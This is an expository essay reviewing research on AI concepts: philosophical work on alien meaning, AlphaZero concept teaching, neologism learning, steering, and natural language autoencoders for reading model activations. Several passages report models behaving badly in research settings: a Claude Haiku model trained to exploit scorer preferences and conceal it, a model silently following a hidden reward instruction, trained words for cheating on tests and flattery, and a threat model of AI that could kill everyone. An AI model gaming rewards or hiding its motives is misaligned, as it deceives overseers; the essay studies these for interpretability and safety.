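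Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider differences deeper than where a machine draws the boundaries of its concepts. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic logs, and finds a common factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would only need a name. But it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" so awkwardly that people could hardly tell what sort of thing it was.

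In that case, everyone would at least know that the system was sorting things into a category. Cappelen and Dever then imagine an AI mapmaker that is free to redesign its own methods. It adopts strange projections and merges distance with time and politics, until its maps mean nothing to anyone. Cappelen and Dever suggest that even a language model's sentences, if they mean anything, might differ in meaning from the ordinary English sentences they look like. For example, they might express constraints on probabilities rather than claims that are true or false.

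Translation is impossible in such cases by definition, because humans have no equivalent concept to translate into. Cappelen and Dever offer two substitutes. *Bridging* means finding a human content that plays a similar role. "Ouch" expresses a pain and "I am in pain" reports one, so their meanings differ, but a listener who treats the first as the second will manage well enough. *Integration* means adopting the alien concept itself. People could introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever property makes the system's red light flash. If "gloobish" only means "whatever makes the light flash", they have gained very little, much as someone who knows no Greek gains little from coining a word for whatever the first line of the *Iliad* means. The word needs to mean that property itself. Among human speakers, deferring to an expert can achieve this, but it is unclear whether anyone can defer in the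 right way to a machine that may have no knowledge or intentions.

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks the deaths example is not very alien. An odd category such as Goodman's "grue" may be hard to learn, but a word for it would still be an ordinary predicate, a term that is true of some things and false of others. He reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure. Such a language might have sentences that contain nothing like names and predicates, or it might have no sentences with truth conditions at all.

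A language can look strange and still express familiar concepts. Eklund gives the example of the string "Socrates Plato", which looks like nonsense. If a community adopted the convention that two names in a row mean that their bearers are identical, the string would mean that Socrates is Plato, which is false but familiar. Eklund does believe that truly alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument against them.

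Eklund connects them with AI because people may learn language using inborn structures specific to language, as the linguist Noam Chomsky holds, while networks learn it with general methods. A language that networks developed among themselves might then lack the structure of human languages. Eklund calls this speculative, and he sees no reason why a general learner could not acquire a human language with its structure intact.

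Philosophers have described alien conceptual structure as a possibility, but no working system has yet provided a clear example. The mismatches in the studies above all concern boundaries and emphasis. For example, if a self-driving car's concept of "pedestrian" excludes people with bicycles, the car has an ordinary concept that covers the wrong set of people. This error can kill someone, but existing theories of meaning can account for it.

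### If concepts did not translate at all

Wentworth has also considered what would follow if his hypothesis were false. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he guesses that whether it is true is his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone. Wentworth imagines AI systems far more powerful than people, in which no human concept has a faithful equivalent, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit. Nobody could give such a system human values or even an instruction, because it could not represent what the words mean. If it aimed to keep "humans" in existence, it would preserve whatever fell under its own category, and might replace people with something that needed fewer resources. People who inspected its activations would find only rough correlations with human concepts, and these would fail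 in new situations.

Wentworth puts the probability at about 10–20% that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction, and says that if so, a 99% chance of doom would be a reasonable estimate. He admits that this story is too simple. The more realistic worry, he says, is that a translation between human and AI concepts exists but is so long that instilling it would take very high precision.

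Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is milder than the view Wentworth attributes to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects concepts about action to differ more, and what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings, to differ most. "Easy to understand" is an example. A machine that never experiences effort might lack this category and instead sort problems by which of seven families of methods solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, so on his view the concepts that matter most to people are the least likely to carry over.

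Another commenter objects that a machine has to predict people, and people's behaviour depends on their internal workings. An efficient model of anything closely tied to human behaviour should therefore represent human values fairly explicitly. Even people's muddled statements about their values would be worth modelling, because people act on them. The commenter compares this with predicting students' mistakes on a mathematics problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer.

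This is a good objection to the extreme story. Training a language model to predict text about what people find easy to understand strongly favors representing that category, even if nothing is ever easy or hard for the model itself. The commenter does not claim that the machine would share the values it represents, and communication does not require it to. An engineer's word only has to pick out the machine's representation of what people mean by it. But a model of people also includes a model of their errors. If the word picks out a representation of what people would *call* a pedestrian in a blurry photograph, the system will reproduce their mistakes along with their concept.

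### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If machines have concepts that people lack, it matters whether people can learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest chess players. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* is the final version of their study.

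AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search procedure that uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if a concept motivates a plan, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation after *t* moves of a rejected one. They looked for a list of coefficients *v* whose weighted sum, of the same kind as in the pedestrian example, satisfies

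*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every move *t*.

For a plan that works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so an algorithm picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. A list of all zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the difference has to exceed some margin. Further comparisons with lines that branch off later in the plan help rule out accidental patterns. The procedure uses no human labels.

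Schut and colleagues looked for promising positions by comparing two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, only 75 rating points apart, and keeping the positions where the two versions chose different moves. They chose layers by comparing activations for positions from AlphaZero's games with activations for positions from grandmasters' games, and counting the independent directions in which each set varied. In layer 19, the activations varied in 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions varied in almost the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games.

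The search for coefficients produces many candidate concepts, including known ideas and patterns that fit a single position. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if another network could learn it, which removed 97.6% of them. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. With 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

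A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than one trained on a concept's examples, which suggests that those examples taught something specific. But the student trained on the concept's examples also did better than the other student on random positions, so the examples may have taught some general chess as well as the concept.

The novelty filter approximated each remaining concept vector *v* using *k* of the main directions in the human games, and then using *k* of the main directions in AlphaZero's games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every *k* tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

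The novelty score is an indirect measure of what people lack. It compares how AlphaZero's network represents positions from two sets of games, and does not test human understanding. Grandmasters may understand an idea but seldom play it, because they distrust it or because their opponents avoid the positions where it works. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a discovered concept may be closely related to familiar ones, and that what is new may be the way it combines or applies them.

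Each of the four players had won a world championship of some kind. First they solved puzzles from three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

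| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives player 4's gain as 6 percentage points, but going from 6 correct out of 16 to 7 out of 15 is a gain of about 9. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

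In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, and then withdrew the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White could give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, usually worth six together. White stands better after this sacrifice only because the Black pawn has advanced; otherwise White would be lost. Another puzzle for the same concept requires pushing a pawn away from White's own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

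Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not immediately clear what makes these two puzzles examples of one concept. They measured how the concept relates to ones that people have labelled, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. They suspect that, among other differences, AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. It also trained only to play the best move, whereas human players may choose a move because the opponent is tired or short of time.

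The gains are encouraging, but the statistical evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time.

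The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without studying AlphaZero's solutions. The new puzzles might have been easier, although Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. The players might also have learned to look for a surprising move whenever a natural one was available, which would raise their scores without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it matters less for players who already search for surprising moves routinely. They call the study a proof of concept. Hewitt and colleagues make the stronger claim that the grandmasters successfully learned the concepts.

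The study makes it plausible that some machine concepts lie just beyond what experts know and that experts can learn them from examples. It cannot show how common such concepts are, because the filters discarded nearly every concept that another network failed to learn quickly. The pupils were also exceptional, and a beginner would probably learn nothing from the same puzzles.

Like the labels for "pedestrian", a few correct moves fit neighbouring concepts as well as the intended one. Schut and colleagues suggest that players could try their own moves against AlphaZero and study its replies, which would let them look for positions where these concepts recommend different moves.

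## Teaching a model a new word

The grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts from examples, without names for them. Someone teaching a language model a human concept can give it both examples and a name. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added neologisms, or newly coined words, to a model's vocabulary and used examples to give each word a meaning. The method comes from the position paper in which Hewitt and colleagues argued that people need new words for machine concepts. They first tried it there, on words for the length and variety of responses.

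### How the method works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the token's embedding, and everything the model computes about the token starts from it. To teach a model a word for short answers, a researcher would:

1. freeze all the model's weights;
2. add a token, say "~short", and copy its starting embedding from an unrelated word;
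3. collect questions, each with a preferred response that shows the concept and a rejected response that does not;
4. add "Give me a ~short answer." to every question;
5. adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, so that the preferred responses become more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

If a user leaves the new word out of a prompt, the model behaves exactly as it did before. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) replicated the method in Mistral 7B, where the word adds only 4,096 numbers to the model.

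The training minimises a quantity called the loss:

*L* = −log σ(β(*g*⁺ − *g*⁻)) − log σ(β*g*⁺)

- *x* is the question together with the sentence that contains the new word, *y*⁺ is the preferred response and *y*⁻ is the rejected one.
- *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces response *y* to prompt *x* with the current embedding, and *p*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability before training.
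- *g*⁺ = log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) is how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, and *g*⁻ is the same for the rejected response.
- σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how strongly these changes count. Park and colleagues used 0.2.

Before training, *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are both 0, so the loss is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10, the loss falls to −log σ(4) − log σ(2), or about 0.15. The second term is there because the first depends only on the difference between the two. If the preferred response fell by 10 and the rejected one by 30, the first term would be just as small, but the second would push the total up to about 2.14. (The formula in Hewitt and colleagues' paper has a plus sign where the starting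 probabilities should be subtracted. Park and colleagues give it with a minus.)

When Hewitt and colleagues trained only on the preferred responses and left out the rejected ones, the words' average score fell from 92% to 70%.

### Seven words for Gemma

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They sampled three responses to each of 700 questions, which gave 2,100 training examples, and kept another 100 questions for testing. A stronger model wrote the preferred responses under instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". The rejected responses represented Gemma's default behaviour.

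They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's default answers (0%) and the training data (100%):

(score with the word − default score) / (training data score − default score)

The table also gives scores for two things they obtained by asking Gemma about each word, a long description and a synonym.

| Concept and measure | Default | Training data | With the word | Gap closed by word | By description | By first synonym |
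|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short text (words) | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Heavy use of "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% | 76% | 23% |
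| Wrong answers (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | | | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Six of the seven words worked almost perfectly. The word for long text moved Gemma only about a third of the way to the target, but a plain English description did little better, so Gemma may struggle to write at such length. Words for five odder concepts, such as mentioning islands or payments, mostly worked about as well as a prompt that explicitly described the concept.

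All seven concepts already had an English instruction, because the stronger model needed one to write the training data. The experiment shows that the method can convey a concept, but not that any of these concepts needed a new word. Park and colleagues directly compared the new words with plain English instructions. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to young children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%.

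### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues were surprised to find that Gemma could often describe its new words, although its training included no descriptions of them. They call this self-verbalisation. Because a model might invent a description, they check it with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the prompt with the description and measures whether the answers change in the same way.

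To get the long descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what kind of responses it stood for, and nearly identical questions without the word. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then condensed both sets of replies into one instruction. The 83% in the table is therefore the score of a text that Gemini wrote from Gemma's replies, which often displayed the behaviour as well as describing it.

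The word for heavy use of "like" shows why this matters. Gemma's replies about it mention short thoughts, isolated details and enthusiasm. They are full of "like" but never mention using it. Gemini's summary nevertheless includes an instruction to use fillers such as "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed the habit in Gemma's writing. If so, even the 32% overstates what Gemma could report about this word.

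A description can also score high when its meaning differs from the word's. The stronger model was instructed to be factually wrong or otherwise incorrect when it wrote the training responses for "wrong answers". The description that scored 127% is an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, and not to write complete sentences. A judge that rates wrongness from 1 to 10 will give such replies high marks, but a teacher who wanted plausible wrong options for a quiz could not use them. Plug-in evaluation can show that a description moves the same score as the word, but this doesn't establish that the two apply to the same set of responses.

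The synonyms are even worse, and nearly half of their 25% average comes from one good result, "statement" for the single-sentence word. Many seem to be left over from the starting embedding. The word for heavy use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for wrong answers also started from "single" and produced "small", "tiny" and "little". The word for short text started from "accurate" and produced "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Asking for an "accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap for short text without any training, and "exact" closed 36%, only nine percentage points more.

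### A "lack" answer

One odd synonym came from an informal early experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for single-sentence answers and then prompted Gemma for ten synonyms. The output gave a confabulated etymology, that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence" and seven others.

They tried "lack" anyway, adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. This cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the answers in its training data. Gemma's tiramisu recipe listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." Adding the same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not been taught the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

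Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on a model. The example is striking, but I am not so sure that the synonym is machine-only.

A person who received such a strange request might also guess that it meant a meagre answer. Hewitt and colleagues don't report testing unrelated words in the same sentence, which would show how much any odd request shortens the answers. Their later list of synonyms gives a partial check. The word "record" left the average at 42.8 sentences, while "text" cut it to 17.7. The effect on Gemini is more surprising, but both models come from Google and may have learned the association from similar training data.

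### Using the word in sentences

A word is more useful than a switch if people can combine it with other words. Hewitt and colleagues tested five of their words in prompts that asked for two concepts at once. Words trained only with "Give me a ... answer" closed 52% of the gap on average. Training with sixteen different sentences, six of them negated, raised this to 76%. A variant that also kept the embeddings small improved results for single words but closed only 54% of the gap for pairs.

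For requests such as "Give me a not ~flattery answer", the score was 100% minus the usual score. Words trained with one sentence scored 76%, and those trained with sixteen scored 89%. Both scores are below the 100% that a model would get by ignoring the request and giving its default answer. A score of 76% means that the negated word still moved the answers about a quarter of the way towards the concept. Training for the higher-scoring words had also included the negated test sentences.

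Users can also teach a word by putting examples in the prompt, which requires no training. With ten examples, Gemma closed an average of 46% of the gap across five concepts, compared with about 100% when it used the trained words. The larger Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 96% and 86% from the same kind of prompt. The advantage of training an embedding may therefore be much smaller for strong models.

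In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues taught a model three words together. "Short" meant a shorter answer, "numerical" meant an answer with more numbers, and "likely" meant an answer that a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer, a concept with no everyday name. They compared using these words with giving the model five examples in the prompt. They scored combinations by the harmonic mean of the individual success rates, which is low if any one rate is low.

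| Request | New words | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Numerical | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Likely | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Short and numerical | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The new words helped most with "likely", where five examples probably reveal very little about the concept. They had no advantage for "short" and "numerical", which Gemma could pick up from the prompt. The training data included every combination in the table, so the experiment does not show whether the new words work in combinations the model was not trained on.

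Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) tested that in *Skill Neologisms*. They trained words for two logical skills, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, separately on a small Llama model, with 300 examples for each. The model then wrote short texts that used both skills with high accuracy, though it had never trained on the two words together. Park and colleagues' two words combined less well. In a prompt that asked for both, the word for short answers still closed 84.5% of the gap, but the word for child-friendly answers closed only 23.4%.

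### Steering vectors

Researchers can also convey a concept by changing a model's activations. They run the model on prompts with and without the desired behaviour, then subtract the average activation without it from the average with it. The difference is a steering vector *v*. While the model writes, they replace the activation *a* at some layer with *a* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A user can subtract the vector to reverse the effect, but cannot use it in a sentence like a word.

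Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, cite earlier evidence on requirements a program can check, such as length or language. In that evidence, steering vectors helped models follow written instructions, but the vectors alone worked far worse than the instructions. Radevski and colleagues instead trained new input tokens to reproduce the effect of written instructions, and found that single tokens worked about as well as the instructions.

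They also trained a token for "and" on pairs of behaviours, keeping the tokens for those behaviours frozen. The "and" token worked with behaviours it hadn't been trained on, such as answering in German, and with three behaviours at once. The model had apparently learned something general about combining requests, at least simple ones like these.

### Whether this is communication

Hewitt and colleagues present neologism learning as a way for people and machines to communicate. But a new word gets its meaning from a finite set of examples, which, like the labels for "pedestrian", may fit several concepts. Suppose a researcher uses one example, in which 472 becomes 247, to teach a model a word for an operation on digits. The word could mean "sort the digits in ascending order" or "move every digit one place to the right and the last to the front". Berthon and colleagues used both operations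 in their experiments, and their paper happens to illustrate both with this example.

More varied examples help a model use a new word in new combinations. Berthon and colleagues trained a word for replacing odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, always with 100,000 examples. When the examples used the word only by itself, the model got 36% of answers right on tasks that combined the word with an operation it had never appeared with in training. When the examples combined up to three operations, this rose to 85%. Giving each word more capacity, by using more than about 20 tokens for it, lowered accuracy on new combinations, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed nearly perfect.

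When the examples fit more than one concept, the frozen model affects which one the new embedding captures. This is often an advantage, because a model that already has a concept of brevity will probably use it to fit examples of short answers. But the embedding can only work through the model's existing weights. Berthon and colleagues note that methods of this kind need a task that is not too different from what the model has already learned. If a model had nothing like the Korean concept *jeong*, a new embedding could at best pick out the nearest concept it has. Replacing the examples with written definitions, as *Concept Tokens* (2026) proposes, does not remove this limit, though it does let the model draw on language it already knows, like a learner in Harnad's dictionary example who already has a first language.

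People may also learn nothing from a word that the model uses well. A user can ask for a "likely" answer and get one without knowing what makes an answer "likely" to Gemini. The word then resembles Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish" when "gloobish" means only "whatever makes the light flash".

Knowing a word involves recognising what it describes as well as producing it. Someone who gives short answers on request but cannot tell which of two answers is shorter has hardly learned "short". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested whether two small Qwen models could recognise answers that showed a new word's concept, and whether they chose the same one of two answers regardless of order. Words trained only through "Give me a ... answer" failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and loss function. Words trained on direct questions, such as whether an answer contained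 the concept, passed in 17 of 18 runs.

Even these better words did not always have a settled meaning. Africa and Holmes trained four words in the same way for a form of cheating in which a program works only on the given test. They then trained models on examples of cheating with one of the words in the prompt, so that the models would associate cheating with that word. When the word was left out of the prompt, the models cheated on between 4% and 14% of new problems, depending on which word had been used in training. Repeating the later training with the same word changed the result by only about 1.4 percentage points. For another concept, harassment, the preferred and rejected answers also differed in formality, and Africa and Holmes suspect that the words never separated harassment from formality.

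They also asked three larger models about a word for reckless advice on extreme sports. The word's training had started from the embedding of "thing". Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", with a few mentions of "risky" and "careless". OLMo answered "entity" and "object", much as if the word still meant "thing". Gemma answered "understand", "lied" and "succeed". Yet all three models scored at least 93% when they used the word to recognise reckless advice or compare two answers.

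## Translating internal states into English

A model can use a word well and still describe it badly, as Africa and Holmes found with the word for reckless advice. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to translate a model's activations into English without relying on how the model describes itself.

### Labels and questions

The simplest approach is to label small parts of a network one at a time, such as single neurons. Each neuron contributes one number to an activation. A person or another language model reads the texts on which that number is highest and writes down what they have in common. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often label features instead. Features are patterns that researchers find with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them. *Natural Language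 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so someone has to work out afterwards what each pattern means.

A good label should predict which new texts will activate the feature. OpenAI researchers automated this test for the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023. They warned that the test cannot distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something that usually occurs alongside it. For example, if everyone on foot in the test footage is on a crosswalk, the labels "pedestrian" and "person on a crosswalk" will score equally well.

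A label may accurately describe a feature that the network doesn't need. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". Some features were far more active when one particular name was the right answer. After fifteen of them were removed at once, the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 98% of prompts.

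A more flexible approach is to train a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt did this with a method called LatentQA. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a typical training example. A user tells a model to build a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. Researchers record an activation from the conversation and train the second model to answer a question about how the assistant will engage the user. The researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction. Karvonen and colleagues named such models activation oracles and improved them by training them first on simpler tasks, such as recovering the text that led to an activation.

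When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift scores by ten percent in either direction. The oracles also confabulated. When asked about a reply to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one produced a story about making a brand name memorable. The training recipe was minimal, which probably made both faults worse. But any oracle needs training examples with known answers and someone to think of the right question, so it is poorly suited to finding a concept that people lack.

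### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, proposed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is a pair of models. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to recover the activation from the text alone. It works as follows:

1. The target model, the one that researchers want to understand, reads some text. They record an activation *h* from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
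2. The *verbaliser*, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed request to describe a vector. The activation *h* takes the place of one word's embedding in this request. The verbaliser writes four or five short snippets of text.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer *h* came from, reads only the snippets. A learned adjustment to its final activation gives a guess *ĥ*.
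4. The distance between *h* and *ĥ* determines the score.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word's embedding. For a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The first explanations an NLA learns to write are therefore one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

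The two models then train together to reduce the loss

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor can learn this in much the same way as the driving network learned from labelled frames, with the true activation in place of the human label. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because its words affect the loss only through what the reconstructor does with them. In the versions for openly available models, it writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those with smaller errors more likely. A penalty discourages it from straying too far from the style it learned in the warm start.

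Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed *h̄*, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

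The method requires a lot of computation. Joint training for an open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Each explanation then takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A mouse and a Russian reply

The loss doesn't require explanations to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them against other evidence. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line.

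To test this, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they used the difference between the two as a steering vector. When they added this vector strongly enough to the model's activation at the line break, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering worked only about half the time, and some results were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

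The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received a hidden instruction offering a reward for even numbers, and a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit had changed the consequence of even numbers in the explanation without specifying which number to give. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, though, and the experiment apparently could not be repeated through Anthropic's public service.

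In the most useful case, explanations of activations helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. The model replied in Russian to one message whose only obvious cue was a mention of vodka. The explanations referred to Russian even before that mention, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. It is hard to think of a question for an activation oracle that would have led to the same discovery, unless somebody already suspected the answer.

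Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to behave deceptively. The model had learned from invented documents that the programs that score AI answers have 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit most of them and hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator with an NLA could identify the cause of this behavior without seeing the model's training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not help.

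The verbaliser, however, started as a copy of the same altered model, so it had also learned about the invented documents and might have supplied the idea itself. But an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual preferences and not the scoring programs, which suggests that the explanations depended on what was in the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a cleaner test, using models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. Verbalisers trained only on the original models, which had no such secret, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They could not have copied it from the conversation, though they might have inferred it from hints in the activation.

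### False details

NLA explanations often contain confabulations about the text that the target model has read. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors remained about as frequent throughout training, even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They advise reading explanations for recurring themes and checking any important conclusion in another way.

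The researchers had reason to hope that training would remove false claims, because a claim that doesn't match the activation should contribute little to the reconstruction. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than losing a false one on average, but the pattern was too noisy to be much use for identifying individual false claims.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), a single-author preprint, suggests one reason for the errors. In a released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, most of the specific facts that the explanations should contain were missing from the activations. After correcting for lucky guesses, a probe recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18% of the time. The warm start may add to the errors, because the instructions for writing the summaries called for specific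 examples from the text. A verbaliser therefore learns to write in a detailed style whether or not the activations contain the details.

Directly rewarding accuracy helps somewhat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for another open model, Qwen3-8B. For the last 50 rounds of training, they added a reward for claims that a judging model could verify and a penalty for claims it could refute. The explanations became substantially more accurate but less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had inserted into the activations. Applying the reward throughout training produced vague, hedging explanations, which are an easy way to avoid false claims.

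More training does not reliably help either. In the same study, every measure of usefulness improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions continued to improve, but the explanations became less likely to reveal when a book was written or which method the model was using for a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may drop information useful to an investigator to make room for information more useful to the reconstructor.

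### What a good reconstruction depends on

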